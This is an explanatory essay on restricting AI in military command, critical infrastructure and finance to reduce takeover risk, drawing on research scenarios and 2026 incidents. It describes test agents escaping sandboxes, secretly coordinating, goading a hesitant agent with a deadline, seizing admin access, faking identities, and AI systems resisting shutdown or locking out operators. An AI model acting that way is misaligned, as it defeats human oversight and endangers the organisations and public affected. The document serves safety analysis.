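# Restricting AI in military command, critical infrastructure and finance to prevent AI takeover

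## What are takeover affordances, and what does it mean to restrict them?

Restricting AI in military command, critical infrastructure and finance is a proposed safeguard against AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will. A commander can order a strike, a grid operator can cut power to a region, and a fund manager can move billions. An AI system that took over one of these jobs would gain the same control, and if its goals later turned out to conflict with those of the people around it, it would already be in a strong position. Control of weapons, a power grid or large funds is therefore a *takeover affordance*, a resource or channel that would materially help an AI system seize power. The restrictions either keep AI out of such positions or let it in gradually, as evidence about its behaviour accumulates.

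### One model, two jobs

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, tools and instructions it runs with. The model alone determines little of what the system can do to the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), illustrates this with two military uses of AI. One system only scans and transcribes documents from an archive, while the other works inside an active targeting system. Even if both used the same model, with identical weights (the numbers fixed by training), a bad error in the archive would garble a document, whereas a bad error in targeting could kill people and widen a war.

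An AI system's *deployment context* is its task together with the setting in which it performs that task. Here the setting is the armed forces in each case and only the task differs, yet the Playbook counts only the targeting job as "high-stakes". So the restrictions don't require keeping AI out of defence ministries or power companies altogether.

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes two ways this can happen. First, a developer may train the model towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the model may draw the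 wrong lesson from its training. One game-playing agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and kept heading for that place after researchers moved the coin. A targeting model that learned from officers' approval could go wrong in the first way and propose strikes that merely look convincing.

Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from pure malfunction, in which a system breaks down without pursuing any unintended goal. Their example is a rare string of characters that made some early GPT models explain an unrelated word. Barring a model from giving the order to fire guards against both kinds of failure, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

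### Degrees of loss of control

*Loss of control* occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, with severe harm. AI takeover is the extreme case. The definition here includes severe harm because the official definitions otherwise cover very different cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Taken literally, that includes a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

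Stix and colleagues respond by dividing the territory into three degrees, which they derive from a survey of published scenarios.

- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm and are easy to contain. Its ceiling is a loss of about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to decide which incidents count as national events. The deleted database belongs here, and so does the case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one.
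- *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. An AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing would usually fall here.
- *Strict* loss of control covers harm that is total and permanent, above all human extinction.

They use "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees. In the running example, a garbled archive is a Deviation at worst, while a targeting system that provokes a war could reach the Bounded degree within hours.

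The degrees are useful vocabulary but only rough measurements. Stix and colleagues place each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but they estimate both from a single figure for economic damage. A severe but brief disaster therefore gets the same rating as one that does equal economic damage and is hard to stop, and they list such cases among the questions for later research. The scheme also fits takeover imperfectly, because it describes the Strict degree mainly in terms of extinction, whereas a takeover could leave people alive but permanently without a say. That outcome seems to belong with the Strict cases, since the scheme's upper boundary is the point at which humanity loses control over its future.

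Bengio and colleagues have since moved towards the same range. In their 2026 edition, they describe regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible", which covers both Bounded and Strict cases.

### Capability, affordance, permission

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when it has suitable means. An *affordance* is a resource or channel in its surroundings through which it can affect the world. The Playbook takes the term "affordance" from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo Research paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023). The paper looked for a better guide to risk than the usual distinction between training a model and deploying it, because a model that learns while interacting with the real world can already do damage during training. It argued that auditors should look at what the system has access to and review any decision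 to give it more.

To make this precise, they divide capabilities into three kinds. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do by using its present affordances to get more. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but not the contextual or reachable capability. In their example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it could find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

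The archive model may have every skill that targeting requires, but it has no sensor data and no connection to a gun battery, so it cannot select a target. For now, targeting is only an absolute capability. Whether it is also reachable depends on what else is connected to the archive's network and whether a sufficiently capable system could persuade someone to add a new connection.

A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. An AI system may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. If it has permission to post but no access to the site, it still cannot post. In the targeting job, the sensor feed and the message line to the battery are affordances. The system might have permission only to rank possible targets for an officer, which is *decision support*, or it might also have permission to send the fire order.

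Writers use "affordance" and "capability" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, applies "affordances" to a system's components and design, and counts executing code as a capability. Sharkey and colleagues would call the code interpreter an affordance. Two policies meant to limit capabilities may therefore limit different things.

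### The three levers of the Playbook

Stix and colleagues think policy should ideally identify the capabilities that make loss of control possible and draw the line there. They consider this unworkable for now because researchers disagree about which capabilities belong on the list, what each one consists of, and what level is dangerous. The Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report both include deception and self-replication, but the report adds items such as persuasion and offensive hacking, while the Code includes behaviours such as power-seeking. Researchers also disagree about whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a danger. Thresholds differ between companies too. When the Playbook appeared, Anthropic's first threshold for AI that does AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher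 at the company, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over its historical rate. There was also no accepted way to account for several moderate capabilities that become dangerous in combination.

Operators, by contrast, choose what they connect a system to, and those connections are on record. The Playbook therefore works with three things outside the model.

The operator first considers the deployment context, deciding whether the job is high-stakes, tracing how a failure could spread into connected systems, and giving up some deployments altogether. Next, for each affordance, the operator asks whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. The remaining affordances get the narrowest permissions that still allow the work, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. In an example about an email assistant, Stix and colleagues remove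 internet access, because answering mail does not require it, and permission to delete messages, because archiving them is enough and can be reversed.

The archive model is easy to restrict this way because it only needs to read one folder of scans and write to another. The targeting model is harder, since it is useful because of its sensor feed and its link to the battery, and cutting these back soon makes it not worth deploying. In such cases, restriction depends mostly on the first lever, the decision whether to use AI for the job at all. Stix and colleagues would reject giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes using the same lever in the US government. Congress would name certain uses in which AI is forbidden by default, and the president would have to win a vote on a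 specific system, with its guardrails and authorised users, to lift the ban.

The framework does not avoid the dispute about capabilities as fully as it first appears to. To use its checklist, an operator must judge what behaviour an affordance would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system is capable enough to manipulate people into granting it more affordances. An operator who cannot answer those questions has to assume the worst, which leads to a much stricter policy than the framework's modest wording suggests. Stix and colleagues also expect the levers to weaken over time, as economic and strategic pressure pushes AI into more sensitive work.

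Bengio and colleagues adopt much the same scheme. They say a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Three factors describe that environment. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. *Access* corresponds to the Playbook's affordances, and *permissions* has the same meaning in both documents. They note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. The agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation, because Bengio and colleagues cite the Playbook as their source for the three factors and Stix was a member of their writing group.

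### Why weapons, utilities and money

The Playbook calls a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time make one failure likely to set off others. Military targeting and power grids meet both conditions. Stix and colleagues' initial list of such contexts is the military, critical national infrastructure and AI research itself. They treat finance as part of infrastructure, pointing out that an EU cybersecurity directive counts banking and financial market infrastructure among its highly critical sectors.

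Weapons, utilities and capital matter for takeover because whoever controls them can make other people comply. Severity doesn't fully explain the focus on takeover, since a chemical plant can explode without giving anyone lasting power. Weapons make people comply by force, and utilities do it through dependence. An AI system that runs utilities also becomes hard to switch off without causing harm once hospitals and ports rely on them. Money is the most flexible of the three because it can buy the other two, along with computing power and human help. In one scenario that the Playbook collects, an AI system steals billions, bribes people to approve its changes to software, and empties the bank accounts of those who try to stop it.

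AI research is dangerous in another way, because a misaligned system working on it could influence how capable its successors become. This affects what AI systems can do more than what they control.

### What a deployment restriction is not

A *deployment restriction* is a rule on where an AI system may be used and what it may do there. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the alternatives by following harm along a chain from an AI system's development, through its spread to users, to its use and the resulting damage. Limits on training act at the first stage by preventing a model from being built. Limits on who may use a model act at the second, for instance when a company releases it only to vetted customers. A later intervention, which the paper calls avoidance, keeps an AI system away from the resources and actuators that a harmful action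 requires. One of its examples is regulation that bars automated decisions from certain high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials.

In the running example, a limit on training would mean the model does not exist, and a limit on access might mean the ministry cannot obtain it. Under a deployment restriction, the ministry may use the model freely in the archive but may not connect it to the guns.

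Bernardi and colleagues give two reasons to want rules of this later kind. Controls on development get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing when OpenAI trained it in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Controls on the model also block its good uses along with the bad. The drawback of intervening later is that the capable model still exists. The rule restrains only the operators who obey it, and a rival army may connect the same model to its own guns.

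Alignment tries to give a system the goals its developers intend, whereas restriction limits what the system can do, whatever its goals. Successful alignment would weaken the case for restriction but not remove it, because, as Stix and colleagues argue, a perfectly aligned system can still malfunction. For example, a targeting model can mistake a bus for a launcher even if its goals match those of its commanders.

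## Which takeover scenarios depend on AI being given leverage?

A deployment restriction can stop a takeover only if the takeover needs something that the restriction withholds. Some scenarios begin when people put an AI system in charge of weapons, a power grid or large funds. In others, the system has no such job and gets its leverage by hacking, theft or persuasion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes how people may deliberately deploy a highly capable model in nuclear command, power grids or financial systems and then lose control of it, or how the model may work its way into such systems while pursuing its own goals.

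Stix and colleagues use the term *state of vulnerability* for a situation in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as some malfunction triggers it. People can bring this about by trusting a system too much, accepting risk in return for usefulness, or trying to keep up with a competitor. An AI system can also bring it about by exploiting a security flaw to reach resources that nobody meant it to have. Deployment restrictions directly limit what people hand over, but they can only make it harder for a system to take resources on its own.

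### What the published scenarios contain

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to learn what researchers mean by loss of control. They kept passages that explained in detail how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four published definitions, including those in the EU's Code of Practice and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost and plot it. Eight of the 12 fell in the Bounded degree, where people can still contain the damage, and four in the Strict degree.

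All four Strict scenarios end in human extinction. The Bounded scenarios are two engineered pandemics, two collapses of critical infrastructure, a military conflict, a cyber theft, an economic breakdown and an email tool that slowly makes people distrust one another. Two settings, critical infrastructure and the military, appear in two scenarios each.

These counts show what researchers have imagined in detail, which is a poor guide to what is likely, and Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. Their method also favours extinction scenarios, which pass the test of concreteness more easily because it is easy to put a dollar value on extinction (they average two estimates to get $543.5 trillion). They exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so the survey does not cover futures in which people survive but lose their influence.

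In four of the 12 scenarios, people give the AI its leverage: control of a grid, administrator rights over computer networks, authority to launch drones, or a role in military coordination. In three others, the AI takes it. One hacks banks and bribes people, another escapes from its data centre and helps terrorist groups make biological weapons, and a third prepares a virus in secret. Two more describe a web of automated production that people struggle to shut down, and they read like better and worse endings to the same story. The remaining three are the email tool, which seizes nothing, and two general arguments for expecting extinction that don't specify how it would happen. A rule restricting AI in weapons, utilities and finance would therefore apply directly to about a third of the sample.

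### A system that abuses its post

Suppose a defence ministry's targeting model has acquired a goal nobody intended. It passes its tests, officers connect it to weapons, and it behaves well until it can use them in ways the officers can't stop. A categorical prohibition would keep officers from connecting the model to the weapons, but the model would still have the unintended goal and any skill at hiding it.

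In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the US president wonders in August 2027 whether it is completely safe to integrate the models of a fictional company, OpenBrain, into military command-and-control networks. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient. But outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the company's training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that merely look honest. A month later its newest model, Agent-4, is willing to scheme against the company. In the ending that Stix and colleagues quote, an AI system releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, and drones kill the few survivors.

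The story is fictional, but OpenBrain's answer has a real weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a command post. A ban that stays in place whatever the test results does not rely on that evidence.

*AI 2027* gives less support to the claim that a military restriction would be enough. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and AI systems do most of its research. Keeping them out of the armed forces would deny them influence over military decisions and perhaps control of the drones. But they would still be shaping their successors in the laboratory, and they would not need a military role to spread a pathogen.

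### Many systems that fail together

The second half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a danger from ordinary-looking AI systems spread across the economy. Christiano thinks a failure to align AI probably won't look like a single powerful system taking its creators by surprise. Developers search through huge numbers of possible models and keep those that perform well. A model that seeks influence will also perform well, because good performance is how it gains more responsibility. Such systems provide useful services and sensible advice, but now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being decommissioned. If people deal with these small failures promptly, they may never get a warning large enough to make them change course.

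In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at once. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then makes a few systems malfunction. Their failures worsen the shock, which disrupts more systems. Influence-seeking systems now have less reason to cooperate with existing institutions, since they stand to gain more from holding power after the collapse. The essay also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Their attempt to respond may fail for the same reason.

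In this scenario, no single deployment has to give AI the means to take over. An official who reviews each one separately could approve them all, even though together they make recovery impossible. Restrictions help most if they protect the functions that a recovery would need, such as armed forces, police and electricity. For example, an army in which people carry out the general's orders can still act when its AI systems fail.

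One commenter on Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" complained that readers overlook its military side, in which AI systems end up controlling or creating forces that humanity cannot overcome. Restricting AI in military command would remove an important step by preventing AI from controlling existing forces, though a sufficiently productive automated economy might still build new ones. The restriction would also leave influence-seeking systems in every other part of the economy. Christiano thinks that only an explicit, large-scale effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines would enable people to withstand a failure of those systems, and that the effort might be very expensive.

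It also matters whether the systems are copies of one model. Suppose ten systems each have a 5% chance of turning against their operators. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but a lone defector would probably face nine systems that still work as intended. If all ten are copies that behave alike, the chance of any defection is only 5%, but all ten would defect together, which is the greater worry for takeover. Limiting how many critical posts one model may hold would reduce that risk without banning AI from any post.

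### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence through many small delegations to AI, without any system having to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of that name. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), they consider it more likely than a sudden escape by a superintelligent system and think it could happen without any leap in capabilities.

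The worry rests on the idea that people influence institutions partly because institutions need them. A state that depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Each job that passes to AI slightly reduces that dependence, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

The first half of Christiano's essay describes another mechanism, in which machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and these diverge from what people care about. For example, police forces can reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors can own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money affects the world. People notice and correct the early cases. Later the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something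 has gone wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also describes loss of control as likely to emerge gradually, as models come to influence social, economic and political decisions.

Barring AI from specific roles would address only part of this problem. It would keep people in charge of weapons and utilities, which would preserve some means of reversing course. But people also lose influence when AI takes over hiring, lending, news, product design and advice to officials, none of which looks high-stakes by itself. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends has little control over the decision. Commercial pressure also encourages handing decisions to AI, and Christiano expects states that hold back to fall behind economically and militarily.

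Rules could go further by reserving classes of decisions for people, in courts, ministries and company boards as well as in the army. Such rules would address disempowerment more directly than alignment does, because an AI that does a clerk's job replaces the clerk even if it is perfectly obedient. They would also give up far more of AI's benefits, since they would keep AI out of work where a single failure does little harm.

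The likelihood of the slow route is a matter of judgement, as there is no past case to measure. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), on Windows on Theory, guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors rather than a single event. If so, restricting AI in a few critical roles would address only some of those factors.

### Malfunctions that cascade

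The most detailed scenarios about utilities and weapons in the survey are Kalra and Boudreaux's, published in 2025 in RAND's newsletter *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. In these scenarios, no AI system sets out to rule people.

In the power-grid story, US utilities hand over much of the grid to AI systems that optimise the wrong target. The systems impose increasingly long and frequent blackouts to balance the grid. Consumers buy batteries, which raises demand, so the systems take control of power plants' output and throttle battery production. By 2028 some of the systems block human intervention entirely. They target military bases as inefficient users. China accuses the United States of unleashing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. Governments pull AI out of critical infrastructure, while public services decline and unrest grows.

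In "CyberChain Reaction", an AI security system spreads across many sectors because it sharply reduces incidents. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security, locks out administrators, and treats human delay as a risk and attempts to shut it down as threats. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. When people take the affected systems offline, the AI persists in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow.

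The military story is set in late 2025, which has now passed. An AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches non-lethal jamming drones, but China responds rapidly. Both sides mobilise AI-directed systems, and an arms race begins in Southeast Asia. Regional powers deploy autonomous defences with minimal oversight, and skirmishes become common because the systems interpret threats through incompatible models.

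Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2.3 trillion for the grid failure, $5.5 trillion for the conflict and $13.3 trillion for the security system. These figures rest on heavy assumptions. The grid estimate assumes that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. The security system estimate assumes that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria strikes the whole United States, which gives a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The estimates support only the claim that such failures could be very costly.

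Each scenario depends on a permission that operators could have withheld: to control power plants, to revoke administrators' access, or to launch drones without a person's approval. Without it, the same error would produce a bad recommendation that someone could reject. Restrictions work best against pure malfunctions, because a malfunctioning system doesn't try to get around them. The grid systems are a harder case because they count as misaligned. They pursue a target that nobody intended, and a system that can block its operators might also try to regain access to the controls.

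Restrictions would still leave some accidents possible. Barrett and colleagues note that a control system can cause harm even when every component behaves as intended, and Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become persistent as AI agents enter complex systems. In the military scenario, an American restriction would prevent the first launch but would not apply to the Chinese systems.

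Stix and colleagues class all three outcomes as Bounded, and none of them gives anyone lasting power. These outcomes matter for takeover mainly because a shock such as a blackout or a border war could trigger the correlated failure Christiano describes.

### People who use AI to seize power

An AI system can also help a person or faction take over, even if it is perfectly aligned with whoever commands it. *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson and colleagues (2025) examines this scenario. A coup normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. A leader who can replace them with obedient machines no longer needs their cooperation.

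A rule that requires people to be involved in carrying out military orders gives them a chance to refuse. If a commander tries to seize power, this rule may matter more than alignment, since AI systems that better follow the commander's wishes would be more useful for the takeover.

The weak point of these restrictions is enforcement, because the person plotting a coup may be the one who enforces the rule. A president can withdraw a prohibition that rests only on a presidential order. LawAI's proposal would require the president to win a vote in Congress before certain government deployments of AI, which would be harder for a president to undo than an internal policy.

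Restricting which posts AI can hold also leaves a faction free to use it for planning, surveillance, propaganda or hacking. Restricting who can use AI could even help the faction. Windows on Theory treats concentration of power as one of the ways AI could turn out badly. Letting only a small circle use the best models can reduce other dangers, but it gives that circle an advantage over everyone else. A deployment restriction avoids this problem when it also binds the government. Exempting the armed forces would leave the most useful tools with the people best placed to attempt a coup.

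### A system that breaks in

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which AI breaks into robots, drones, and water and power systems and takes control of them. Participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response. Over four runs, they prioritized cyberanalysis, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared beforehand. All of these would help whether or not anyone had given AI a formal role in the systems it attacked.

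An AI that is barred from running a system may still be able to take control of it. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from hostile AI control. A rule against letting AI run a warehouse or a patrol would leave the robots and their update channel in place.

Still, an AI system that has to break into critical systems faces more obstacles than one that has been given access. Vermeer, also of RAND, describes in Scientific American (2025) what an AI system would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective, control key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and keep operating without human support. His team concluded that a system lacking any one of these would fail. A restriction makes physical control harder to get, so on this analysis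 it could make the whole attempt fail. The conclusion applies only partly to takeover, because a system that seeks power can leave people alive and working for it.

Breaking into a guarded network also takes time and may leave traces that defenders can detect, whereas an AI system that already has the authority it needs can prepare a takeover in ways that look like normal work. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

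The table sets out how a restriction on critical posts bears on each scenario.

| Scenario | Step that the restriction removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One system abuses its post | People connect it to weapons, utilities or funds | The misaligned system, including any role in AI research |
| Many systems fail together | AI takes over the functions needed for recovery | Influence-seeking systems in the rest of the economy |
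| Gradual disempowerment | People give up control of a few critical functions | Delegation in ordinary work, and advice that people always follow |
| A malfunction cascades | A fault can act on breakers, networks or weapons without approval | Bad advice, accidents among working parts, other countries' systems |
| A person or faction seizes power | Machines replace the people who might refuse | Planning, surveillance and hacking; a leader who waives the rule |
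| A system breaks in | The system starts with legitimate access | Hacking, theft, persuasion and remotely updated machines |

### How much risk a restriction removes

A simple formula helps to compare these cases. Let *p* be the chance that an AI system tries to seize power, *s₁* its chance of success if it has the leverage, and *s₀* its chance of success without it. The risk is *p × s₁* with the leverage and *p × s₀* without, so the benefit of a restriction is

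*p × (s₁ − s₀)*.

If, for illustration, *p* is 5%, *s₁* is 40% and *s₀* is 10%, the risk is 2% with the leverage (5% × 40%) and 0.5% without it (5% × 10%). The restriction then removes 1.5 percentage points, or three quarters of the risk.

The proportion of risk that a restriction removes is 1 − *s₀*/*s₁*, which does not depend on *p*. Two people who disagree about how often AI systems will seek power can therefore agree that a restriction removes three quarters of the risk, but they may still disagree about whether it is worth having. If *p* is 0.1%, that restriction cuts the risk from 0.04% to 0.01%, and a modest loss of efficiency might outweigh the benefit. Estimates of *p* are weak. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training will produce influence-seeking systems, and the question is harder to settle by experiment when models recognise tests.

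The formula also leaves out any effect that withholding leverage has on *p*. Christiano's influence-seeking systems cooperate while cooperation serves them, so a system with a poorer chance of success might never attempt a takeover. If the restriction lowered *p* from 5% to 2% and the chance of success to 10%, the remaining risk would be 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. But people would also see fewer failed attempts, which are among the clearest warnings they could get.

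The measure suits some scenarios better than others. For a coup, *p* is the chance that a person tries. For a malfunction, *p* is the chance of a serious fault, and *s₀* is close to zero because a fault in an unconnected system does little. When many systems can fail together, how they behave together matters more than the chance that any one of them fails. The measure does not fit gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any attempt to seize power.

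For a misaligned system, the result is especially sensitive to *s₀*, the system's chance of success without the leverage. If *s₀* were 35% instead of 10%, the restriction would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.75%. Critics of restrictions argue that a highly capable system would be nearly as likely to succeed without the post as with it.

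## Would a highly capable AI gain the leverage anyway?

Suppose the critics are right, and a misaligned system that tries to seize power has a 38% chance of succeeding without a critical post, against 40% if it runs weapons or a power grid. If the chance that it tries is still 5%, the restriction lowers the risk of takeover only from 2% to 1.9%. The benefit is then 5% × (40% − 38%) = 0.1 percentage points, down from 1.5, and a ministry or utility could reasonably ask why it should give up useful automation for so little.

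The 38% figure represents a claim about what a capable system can get for itself. It might break into the networks that control weapons or utilities, persuade people to help it, earn money, or build its own equipment. If at least one of these routes is nearly always open, keeping the system out of particular jobs makes little difference.

### The original arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes an extreme version of this claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He argues that a sufficiently powerful mind, "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would easily gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. In his example, an AI with internet access orders materials from commercial laboratories and pays or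 persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them, producing microscopic machines that copy themselves.

Yudkowsky gives five examples of systems so dangerous that people would not survive a first mistake. People authorised the dangerous work in only one of them. The other four get onto the internet without permission, hack enough computers to build a smarter successor, manipulate people through any two-way channel, or improve themselves until they can do one of these things. He thinks that producing text for people to read is probably enough of a channel. Barring such a system from a grid control room would do little to slow it down.

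He also argues that using AI only for some safe task won't stop a less careful company from building a dangerous system months later. He expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The same objection applies to any restriction that binds only some operators.

Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that are no cleverer than skilled people working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could trade, write software and do research, and spend the proceeds on more computers. To survive an attempt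 to switch them off, they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", with land and servers that officially belong to a human ally.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to defeat people and cooperate to do it. His essay is therefore about *s₀*, the chance that systems without a post would succeed if they tried, and does not address how often they would try.

He expects people to give AI control of many robots and weapons by default, and he thinks a world with few AI systems of any kind may be "even more dangerous", because a single AI could then copy itself with little competition for servers. A rule that keeps AI out of military command while millions of AI systems work in offices would not create that world, so his concern is not a reason to think such a rule would backfire.

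### Breaking in

The strongest 2026 evidence is on intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw that they found themselves. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the activity back to May. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI meant to work separately found a way to leave one another messages and began to divide the work. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. A week later they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

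People had deliberately withheld access to both networks, but the agents obtained it for themselves. This is the best evidence yet for the objection.

The incident was still a long way from a takeover. The agents were looking for answers to their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI had also run the agents with weaker safeguards than its public models have. Both networks belonged to technology companies and could be reached online. A weapons network with no outside connection would be a harder target, and the incident doesn't show whether the agents could have entered one.

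OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An internet connection had been left open by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. But the models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords, so an AI system does not need superhuman skill to enter a poorly protected organisation.

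The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. If more advanced models were reliably better at stopping, *p* would fall as *s₀* rose, which would weaken the objection. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

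The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes unauthorised actions by agents from both companies in the British evaluation. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malicious software, and that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes the same day. Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 had internet access by design in the British test. The case is therefore evidence of what a model may do with internet access, but not of its ability to gain that access.

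### Money, helpers and machines

There is much less evidence for the other routes. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account. It tried several ways to get the money for one, all of which failed, and found a free workaround. This one case doesn't show that AI systems can't raise money, but funding a private headquarters would be far harder than paying for a phone number.

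Still, restrictions are probably less effective at keeping an AI from gaining money than from gaining other kinds of leverage. A system barred from managing a fund could sell software or research to customers who don't know whom they are paying. But it would have to earn a great deal to approach the sum that a large fund's manager controls from the first day.

Persuasion is a more plausible route, since AI systems already advise the engineers and officials who control access. But an AI system may not need to persuade a person. In the OpenAI incident, agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not authorise harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

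The objection overlooks that keeping AI out of critical posts also removes possible accomplices for other AI systems. An outside system may be able to recruit an AI that runs a power grid by sending it a message, whereas it would have to deceive or get past human operators. Restricting AI in such a post therefore lowers *s₀* for every other system.

No incident in 2026 tested whether an AI could build its own weapons or factories. People disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiment. Yudkowsky expects much smarter minds to learn from less evidence than people need. He cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A new machine or material has to work in the physical world, where tests take time and equipment. An AI might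 need far fewer tests than human engineers do, but the AlphaZero example doesn't show that it would need almost none.

### Would anyone notice?

Defenders of restrictions reply that seizing a post is more visible than misusing one, because breaking in takes time and leaves traces.

Hugging Face's experience supports the reply. Its security team, helped by AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July, within a week of the first break-in. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

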